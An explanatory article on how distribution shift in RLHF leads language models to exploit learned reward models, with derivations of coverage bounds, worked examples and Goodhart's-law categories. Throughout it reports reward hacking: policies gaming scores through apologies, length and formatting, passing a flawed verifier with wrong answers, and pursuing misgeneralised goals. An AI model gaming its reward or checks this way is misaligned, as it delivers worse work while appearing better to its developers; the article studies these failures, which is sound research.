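# Distribution shift during reinforcement learning and how it leads language models to exploit reward models

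## How a language model is trained against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The language model then answers many prompts, and training gradually adjusts it to produce answers that score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) established this procedure, and ChatGPT made it famous. RLHF uses a learned score because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The score is therefore an estimate fitted to a limited set of examples, and the method's weakness is that the language model trains on this estimate.

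*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. Training therefore made apologies more frequent, and the run eventually collapsed. This kind of error probably arises because polite refusals, which often deserve to win comparisons on harmful requests, tend to open with an apology. An apology adds nothing to a response to a recipe request, but a reward model that has tied apologies to quality will still raise the score. According to Huang and colleagues, language models have also exploited reward models through length, markdown formatting and emojis.

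### From raw text to a score

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model can write text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and responds with more questions about capitals.

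In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them machine-written. Good demonstrations are slow to write, and for tone or tact there may be no single right answer to imitate. Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one.

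The third stage collects preference pairs. In their statistical survey of the field, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The human rater preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record why. That answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious. Only a large and varied set of pairs can separate these explanations, and if the set doesn't, a reward model may learn the wrong one.

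The fourth stage turns the pairs into a scoring function. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The reward model $r_\varphi(x,y)$, whose adjustable parameters are $\varphi$, maps a prompt and a response to one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to the probability that a judge prefers one response:

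$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\varphi(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\varphi(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\varphi(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\varphi(x,y_w) - r_\varphi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half; a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training then adjusts $\varphi$ to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

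$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\varphi(x,y_w) - r_\varphi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the preference dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points costs 0.13. The same pair ranked the wrong way round costs 2.13.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Both responses answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. The scores are meaningful only for ranking responses to the same prompt.

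The reward model is usually a copy of a language model, often the fine-tuned one, with the last layer replaced by a small linear layer that outputs the score instead of next-token probabilities. The new layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the final token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers for a model the size of LLaMA 7B. Developers commonly train the reward model on the preference data only once, because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

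### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to each prompt $x$. It starts as a copy of the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the supervised fine-tuned model and stays frozen for comparison.

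Each training step draws a batch of prompts, samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this, limits how much a single update can change the policy. In their dialogue experiments, Huang and colleagues drew 64 prompts per step and sampled eight responses to each. One of their baseline algorithms, RLOO, compares each response's score with the average of the other seven, then makes the response more probable if it scored above that average and less probable if it scored below. The score usually applies to the response as a whole, so if a good answer contains an apology, training makes the apology more probable too.

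Left to itself this procedure would chase the score wherever it led, so developers add a charge for moving away from the starting point. The full objective is "reward minus beta times KL":

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\varphi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution from which training draws its prompts, and the inner average runs over the policy's own responses. The last term is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

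$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained one favours responses that the reference policy would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price: a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, a small one lets it pursue reward.

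The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give in their survey:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\varphi(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula makes plain how an error in the score travels. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, and the reward model gives one of them half a point extra for an apology. With $\beta = 0.5$ the optimal policy produces the apologetic one 2.7 times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 148 times as often. The penalty limits the damage only by limiting change of every kind, since it charges the same for a departure that improves the answer as for an equally large one that exploits the score.

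### Where the data come from

A distribution over prompts, $\rho(x)$, assigns a probability to each prompt $x$. If 90% of the prompts in a training set concern cooking, a randomly drawn prompt concerns cooking with probability 0.9. The policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$, assigns a probability to each response $y$ given the prompt. The product, $\rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, is the probability that this prompt and response occur together in training. Two such joint distributions can contain the same prompt-response pairs but differ in how probable each pair is.

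The pipeline as a whole draws on five bodies of data. The sizes in the table are those Lambert gives for InstructGPT.

| Data | Contents | What it trains | Size in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Mostly web text | The base language model | Not part of the recipe |
| Demonstrations | Prompts with good answers | The reference policy | About 10,000 examples |
| Preference data | Prompts, competing responses, verdicts | The reward model | 33,000 prompts |
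| Reinforcement learning prompts | Prompts alone | The policy | 31,000 prompts |
| The policy's current responses | Text sampled during the run | The policy, once scored | New at every step |

The prompts in the middle three rows do not technically need to match, and often they do not. A demonstration needs a writer and a preference pair needs a judge, but a reinforcement learning prompt needs neither because the reward model scores the responses. Teams can therefore extend the reinforcement learning set well beyond the prompts annotators saw, at little cost. The sets also differ because teams often collect them months apart and add prompts for whatever skill they want to improve next. The overlap between sets is not always documented. Lambert thinks InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts were probably a separate set, but the InstructGPT paper does not document whether any came from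 the earlier stages.

Researchers also use reward models that others have trained. For their dialogue experiments, Huang and colleagues trained policies from Meta's LLaMA 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families against a reward model from a third developer, Skywork, using prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Before any reinforcement learning, that reward model picked the preferred response in 72.3% of 1,024 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Noise in the labels, which come from AI judges, probably explains some of the disagreements, but the reward model could still be wrong about many pairs. In their summarisation experiment, by contrast, the policy and reward model had both trained on the same collection of Reddit posts that supplied the reinforcement learning prompts.

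Even there, the limit in the last row of the table applies, because the policy's responses change as it trains while the reward model normally stays fixed. Liu and colleagues describe the general problem using two distributions of prompt-response pairs, the one behind the reward model's training data and the one the optimised policy induces. A reward model that is accurate on the first may not be accurate on the second. The two distributions can differ in their prompts or their responses, and the causes are different in each case.

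### Proxy reward, true reward and over-optimisation

The number that the reward model returns is called the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward, $r^*(x,y)$. Lambert explains in his chapter on over-optimisation that the score is called a proxy because it is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. The difference between the two rewards, $r_\varphi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$, is the reward model's error on a response, up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The harmful errors are positive ones on responses the policy can produce, because optimisation favours high-scoring responses whether or not their scores are accurate.

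Researchers can't observe the true reward directly, and asking people to rate every response in a long training run is expensive. Some experiments therefore use a stronger reward model, called a gold reward model, in place of the true reward. This avoids the expense of human ratings, but the reward being tracked is then the output of another learned model.

Reward model exploitation, which many papers call reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward with responses whose true reward is the same or lower. Over-optimisation describes what happens over the course of a training run. In the definition Lambert quotes, optimising the proxy "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse". This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples more closely but does worse on new ones. A policy can over-optimise even on prompts it has never seen, because the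 fault is in the reward model's score. Lambert recounts an experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's.

Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF because a learned score can never fully capture its target. That may be true if optimisation continues without limit, but it doesn't settle how early performance on the target starts to decline or how far it falls. A change of prompts might affect both.

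### Reward sources in 2026

Learned reward models are now one source of reward among several. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, divides rewards into those a program can compute, such as whether tests pass or a mathematical answer is correct, and those a trained model must estimate. It recommends making tasks checkable by program wherever possible, because a fixed computation gives the same result every time and has fewer flaws to exploit. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

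The reward can also come from a rubric, which breaks quality into explicit criteria. A language model acting as judge assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into a single score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) presents this as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, though one that depends strongly on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with weak judges kept gaining reward while their scores from a reference panel of judges levelled off.

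Developers combine these sources of reward when training a single model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, lists rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, StepFun uses a generative reward model. This is a reasoning model, trained on preference pairs, that estimates how likely a response is to beat a fixed reference answer. A language-model judge scores search tasks. The company's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split, along with a hand-written rule against one known exploit, which sets the reward to zero when a response contains fabricated references.

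In a December lecture, Lambert (2026) cited estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Much of that compute goes to tasks where a program assigns the reward.

The reward models discussed here are learned scorers, mainly scalar models of the Bradley-Terry kind. Generative reward models and language-model judges are also learned scorers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that generative reward models generalize better to data unlike their training data, but they too learned to judge from examples. A program that runs unit tests can be wrong or incomplete, but it has no training distribution for a new prompt to fall outside.

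## Which distribution has shifted: prompts, responses and the data behind each model

A learned reward model and the policy have different training distributions, so a prompt can resemble one model's training data but not the other's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes two layers of generalisation. The language model generalises from its pretraining text and demonstrations, and the reward model generalises from the comparisons it was trained on. If a developer adds tax questions to the reinforcement learning prompts, either model may generalise poorly to them.

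As before, $\rho$ is the distribution of reinforcement learning prompts. The prompts in the preference data have distribution $\rho_{\text{label}}$, and the prompts in the demonstrations used to fine-tune the policy have distribution $\rho_{\text{SFT}}$.

| Shift | Distributions that differ | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, relative to the reward model's data | $\rho$ and $\rho_{\text{label}}$ | The reward model misjudges answers to these prompts |
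| Prompts, relative to the policy's data | $\rho$ and $\rho_{\text{SFT}}$, with the pretraining text behind it | The policy seldom produces a good answer to reinforce |
| Responses | The policy's responses to a prompt and the responses annotators compared | The reward model misjudges this kind of answer |

In every row, only the frequency of prompts and responses changes, and the true reward stays the same. If what people want from a tax answer changed, that would be a separate problem, which Zhao calls concept shift.

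### Each shift can occur alone

At the first step of reinforcement learning, the policy is identical to the reference policy. If the reference policy also wrote the responses that annotators compared, the responses have not shifted. But if the demonstrations included many tax questions and annotators judged very few, those prompts are unfamiliar only to the reward model. The policy can write decent answers to them, but the reward model may rank those answers wrongly.

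Suppose that annotators judged thousands of tax answers and that reinforcement learning uses the same prompts in the same proportions, but that the demonstrations contained no tax questions. The reward model is then well trained for these prompts but the policy isn't, and most of the answers the policy samples may be poor.

Responses can also shift when all the prompt sets match. Nothing is unfamiliar at the first step, but after some hundreds of updates the policy may be writing longer and more apologetic answers than any annotator saw (response drift). Responses can also be mismatched before training begins, because a reward model from another developer, like the Skywork model in Huang and colleagues' dialogue experiments, was usually trained on other models' answers.

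In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model trained on English on pairs of summaries, translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The reward model picked the preferred summary in 72.3% of the original English pairs. Accuracy was 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the responses translated and 64.4% with both. Translating the responses lowered accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts. This ratio shouldn't be assumed to hold for other shifts, because machine translation probably blurs some of the differences between two summaries, and a summary's fluency can be judged without reading the original text.

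*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* used more natural material.

That 2024 paper compared ordinary reward models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, leaving the scoring rule implicit in the policy. To test prompt shift, it trained models on comparisons of Reddit summaries and then had them judge summaries of news articles. The same group of people supplied the human judgements for both. To test response shift, it kept the prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset and replaced the responses with ones from LLaMA 3 models from before and after preference training. The ordinary reward models judged better under both shifts.

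Changing the prompts also changes the responses somewhat, because a summary of a news article reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post. In a pure prompt shift, however, the distribution of responses given each prompt stays the same.

### A bound on how far the scores can mislead

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put prompts and responses into one inequality. They scale both rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and define two joint distributions, one for the data behind the reward model and one for what the policy now produces:

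$$D_{\text{train}}(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\rho_{\text{label}}(x), \qquad D_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\rho(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The symbol $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ denotes both the reference policy in the KL penalty and the source of the responses that annotators compared. Tang and colleagues allow $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to be a mixture of several models.

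Let $J_\varphi(\theta)$ be the training objective with the proxy reward and $J^*(\theta)$ the same objective with the true reward. Both contain the same KL penalty, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is the reward model's average error on the policy's current output:

$$J_\varphi(\theta) - J^*(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}\big[e(x,y)\big], \qquad e(x,y) = r_\varphi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$$

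Training the reward model constrains its error on $D_{\text{train}}$, which is a different average. To get from one to the other, weight each prompt-response pair by how much more often it occurs in reinforcement learning than in the labelled data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\theta}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w\,e], \qquad w(x,y) = \frac{D_\theta(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

A pair that has become ten times as common counts ten times. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger than the product of the two root mean squares, so

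$$\big|J_\varphi(\theta) - J^*(\theta)\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}}_{C(\theta)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}$$

The first factor, $C(\theta)$, is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy's output concentrates on pairs that were rare in the labelled data. The second factor is the square root of the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution.

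The weight $w$ is itself a product of two ratios, $u(x) = \rho(x)/\rho_{\text{label}}(x)$ for the prompt and $v(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the response. Tang and colleagues use this to separate the coefficient into a part for prompts and a part for responses:

$$C(\theta) \le C_{\text{prompt}}\; C_{\text{pol}}(\theta)$$

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\text{label}}}\big[u(x)^2\big]}, \qquad C_{\text{pol}}(\theta) = \sup_x \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)^2\big]}$$

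$\sup_x$ means the largest value over all labelled prompts, so a large change in behaviour on one kind of prompt is enough to raise $C_{\text{pol}}$. $C_{\text{pol}}$ starts at 1 if the reference policy generated the labelled responses, and rises as training proceeds. The developer sets $C_{\text{prompt}}$ by choosing the prompts. Changes in the policy don't affect it, so a KL penalty can't reduce it.

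The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of prompts and sampled responses grows, and a term for the error from clipping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty. Neither affects the reward-model term, so evaluating the policy on more prompts from the same mixture measures the proxy objective more precisely but does not bring it closer to the true objective.

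The theorem limits the error in the reward model's scores and does not include the policy's own training prompts, $\rho_{\text{SFT}}$. The bound can hold even if the policy writes only bad answers to tax questions, as long as the reward model accurately scores them as bad.

### A worked example

Suppose rare prompts make up 5% of the labelled data and 50% of the reinforcement learning prompts. The policy's responses have not changed, so $C_{\text{pol}} = 1$. The reward model overestimates by 0.1 on common prompts and by 0.5 on rare ones.

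On the labelled data the mean squared error is

$$0.95 \times 0.1^2 + 0.05 \times 0.5^2 = 0.022,$$

and its square root is about 0.148. Common prompts have become about half as frequent (0.50/0.95) and rare prompts ten times as frequent (0.50/0.05), so

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{0.95\left(\frac{0.50}{0.95}\right)^2 + 0.05\left(\frac{0.50}{0.05}\right)^2} = \sqrt{5.26} \approx 2.29$$

The bound is therefore $2.29 \times 0.148 \approx 0.34$. The actual average overestimate rises from $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.12$ on the labelled mixture to $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ on the new one. It grows by a factor of 2.5 although neither the reward model nor the policy has changed.

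If the policy also changes, the factors multiply. For example, if it raises the share of padded answers from 10% to 60% on every prompt, then $C_{\text{pol}} \approx 1.94$ and the bound rises to about 0.66.

### The coverage assumption, and the limits of an upper bound

The inequality requires that every prompt-response pair the policy might produce has nonzero probability under $D_{\text{train}}$, and that $C(\theta)$ is finite. In the example, where rare prompts make up half of the reinforcement learning set, cutting their share of the labelled data from 5% to 1% raises $C_{\text{prompt}}$ from 2.29 to about 5.0, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to about 15.8. If the labelled data contains no rare prompts, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound stops being useful well before that, once it exceeds 1, because two rewards between 0 and 1 can never differ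 by more than 1.

The scores can still be good when the coefficient is infinite, because the ratio $\rho/\rho_{\text{label}}$ depends on how often a prompt occurred in the labelled data, not on how much it resembles other prompts there. A French version of an English prompt would count as wholly uncovered if the labelled data were all English, yet translating the prompts lowered the accuracy of LeVine and colleagues' reward model by only two points. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives a related guarantee for simpler, linear reward models and defines coverage through the features of a prompt and response. Roughly, a new pair is covered if its features can be built from those in the training set. This definition is closer to how a neural network generalises, but it depends on having the right features.

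A finite bound can also be large when the shift in prompts reduces the reward model's actual overestimate. If the mean squared error and prompt mixtures stay the same, but all of the error is on common prompts, at about 0.152 each, the mean squared error is still 0.022 and the bound is still 0.34. The actual overestimate, however, falls from 0.145 to 0.076 because training has moved towards rare prompts, which the reward model scores perfectly. A large $C_{\text{prompt}}$ therefore shows that accuracy on the labelled data guarantees little about accuracy on the new prompts. Finding out whether the scores are wrong requires fresh judgements on those prompts.

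Tang and colleagues note that mean squared error against the true reward usually can't be observed from pairwise verdicts. It also includes harmless errors. For instance, if the 0.5 in the example were the same for every response to a prompt, the policy would learn nothing wrong from it.

### How low training error permits high regret

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best available policy. Liu and colleagues stress in their survey that a reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to large regret, because optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

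A small example makes the mechanism concrete. For one prompt, the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time and a bad answer 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The reward model scores the ordinary and good answers exactly right and gives the bad one a score of 1. Its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is 0.001, and only about one test pair in 500 would contain the bad answer, so a standard accuracy check would almost certainly miss the fault. Applying the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives these results:

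| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Share of bad answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 31.9% | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.004 |

Training helps when the penalty is strong, since good answers gain more than bad ones, but when the penalty is weak the policy gives the bad answer almost every time. Lowering the mean squared error would not rule this out. If the bad answer were ten times rarer, the error would be ten times smaller, but the policy would still learn to give that answer under a slightly weaker penalty. Low error guarantees low regret only if something also limits how far the policy can concentrate on rare responses, and the required limit depends on how low the error is.

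The mix of prompts in a test set can hide a fault in the same way. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of the test pairs, a reward model that ranks all of those pairs backwards loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. Half of the prompts used in reinforcement learning might then be of that kind.

The link between the bound and regret takes one line of algebra. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the proxy objective and $\pi^*$ the one that maximises the true objective. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the proxy,

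$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \underbrace{\big[J^*(\pi^*) - J_\varphi(\pi^*)\big]}_{\text{good policy underrated}} + \underbrace{\big[J_\varphi(\hat\pi) - J^*(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{learned policy overrated}}$$

Regret can therefore come from ranking poor answers above good ones, by scoring either the poor answers too high or the good ones too low.

### Two types of reward hacking

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) gave these two errors separate names in *Sail into the Headwind*. They studied offline preference optimisation, which improves a model using a fixed set of comparisons, and did not assume that the model had written the responses being compared. The data can therefore differ from the output of the initial model, the final model or both.

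In Type I reward hacking, a poor response that the data barely cover looks good by chance, and the final model moves towards it. In Type II, a good response that the data barely cover looks bad by chance, and training makes the model worse if the initial model already favoured that response.

Comparison results are partly random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose true reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of comparisons. This randomness averages out over hundreds of comparisons, but when a response appears in only one, the worse response may have won.

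Rashidinejad and Tian proved that this can make standard methods fail even when there are only three possible responses. For Type I, they constructed cases in which the best response supplies more than half of the data and the best policy has a bounded KL divergence from the initial one. DPO and several of its variants still lose more than 0.15 of true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least about 10%. For Type II, the initial model is already the best the method can represent, and training lowers its true reward by more than 0.1 with the same minimum probability. Staying close to the initial model does not prevent either failure, because being close to it is no evidence that the data cover a response.

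These proofs concern offline methods, and they show that bad cases exist but not how common they are. But a separate reward model fitted to the same comparisons would be trained on the same unlucky labels. The three-response problem also has, in effect, a single prompt, so both types can arise without prompt shift. Tang and colleagues use $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in two roles, which obscures a consequence of this distinction for reinforcement learning. When other models wrote the labelled responses, $C_{\text{pol}}$ has to be measured against those models, and it can be large before the first update.

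### Goal misgeneralisation

A policy can exploit a reward model only if the reward model gives a bad response a high score during training. But a policy can also behave badly after training in which every reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this failure as a model keeping its abilities in a new situation but using them in a way that fits a different goal. The feedback was correct but underspecified, meaning that it fitted more than one goal.

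*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied an agent trained to collect a coin in a game. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent received a reward if and only if it took the coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end. In training, going to the end had earned the same reward as taking the coin.

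Shah and colleagues describe a similar agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. If the agent had been exploiting a reward model, the bad behaviour would have received high scores. Scoring the bad responses with the original reward is therefore a reasonable first test of which failure has occurred.

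Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new situation. Neither label applies to a policy that answers tax questions badly because it has not learned tax law.

Language model failures are harder to classify. InstructGPT gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues suggest that its fine-tuning may have contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the labellers were told to put helpfulness first, and might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's authors guessed that the rewards on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case is unclear, and it probably can't be settled without the training rewards.

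The two failures can also occur one after the other in the same run. The annotators whose verdicts trained a reward model to favour apologies may have been right every time, but their verdicts were consistent with both "apologies are good" and "refuse harmful requests". The reward model generalised wrongly from this correct but underspecified data, and the policy then exploited the incorrect rewards.

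### Loopholes in program-based verifiers

A program that checks answers can also reward bad ones, but for a different reason, such as checking only part of the answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an example with a deliberately flawed verifier. The language model receives six digits, each a 1 or a 2, and a table that turns each digit into a pair of digits. The correct answer is a string of twelve digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Of the 1,024 possible strings that end in the right pair, only one is correct, but all of them earn the same reward.

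The policy can exploit this loophole on every prompt, including those it has trained on most. The fix is for the verifier to check the other ten digits. Adding familiar prompts would not help, and neither would collecting more labelled examples, because the verifier was not trained on any.

A change of prompts can still make exploitation more likely when a program assigns the reward. Some programming tasks have weaker tests than others, so a new mixture of tasks may let more incorrect solutions pass. The new tasks may also be unfamiliar to the policy. If the policy rarely finds a correct solution but can easily pass a weak test, most of the responses that earn reward will be incorrect.

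## Exploiting a reward model's errors without leaving its training distribution

A policy can also exploit a learned reward model on prompts and responses that the reward model's training data cover well. Good coverage makes the errors smaller, but some remain because annotators' judgments are noisy and the data are finite.

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. No response becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If that policy also wrote the responses that annotators compared, best-of-n can only return responses that the annotators could have seen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the outcome to the winner's curse in auctions,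 where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

### Choosing the highest score also chooses favourable error

A reward model gives a randomly drawn response the score $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the response's true reward and $e$ is the reward model's error. In a simple example, $q$ and $e$ are independent, and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 2 might come from a good response scored accurately, an average response overrated by 2, or something in between.

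Because $q$ and $e$ have the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing about the scores. At any given score they must therefore have the same average, and the two averages must add up to the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s] = \mathbb{E}[e\mid s], \qquad \mathbb{E}[q\mid s] + \mathbb{E}[e\mid s] = s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[q\mid s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

When a reward model's error $e$ has the same variance as the true reward $q$, on average half of any high score is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for unequal variances, in which the fraction of the score that comes from true reward is $\mathrm{Var}(q)/(\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e))$. If the error has four times the variance of the true reward, that fraction is only a fifth.

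These are the averages for best-of-n in the equal-variance case. The last column is the response part of the coverage coefficient, $C_{\text{pol}}$, which equals $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$ for best-of-n.

| Responses sampled | Score of the chosen response | Its true reward | $C_{\text{pol}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.1 |

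A reward model this noisy is plausible. It would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, slightly above the Skywork model's rate of agreement with its labels in Huang and colleagues' dialogue experiments.

The scores overstate true reward, but true reward still rises in every row. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves the same way here. The optimal policy has an average score of $2/\beta$ and an average true reward of $1/\beta$, so weakening the penalty raises both, and stopping early would only reduce true reward. Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns that true reward can follow as optimisation gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall from the start. With independent normal error, only the first can occur, because a higher score always means higher true reward on average.

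*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one with the highest measured score. It gives the expected overstatement of that score as $(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurements, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. With 16 candidates and the variances above, the overstatement is $0.5 \times 1.41 \times 1.77 \approx 1.25$, as in the table. Because $\kappa_n$ grows slowly with $n$, a more accurate reward model reduces the overstatement much more than sampling fewer responses.

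### The four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. The first, regressional Goodhart, is the selection of favourable error. They model it as above, with a measure equal to the goal plus normal noise. They consider it unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for the measure's error.

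In extremal Goodhart, selecting on a proxy leads to a region where the proxy relates to the goal differently than it did in the data. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways this can happen. The fitted relationship may have been too simple, like a straight line through a gentle curve, which is nearly right within the observed range but badly wrong outside it. Or the fit may have been correct, but the relationship changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was designed for. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

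Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not add information. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that manipulates the proxy to serve its own goal.

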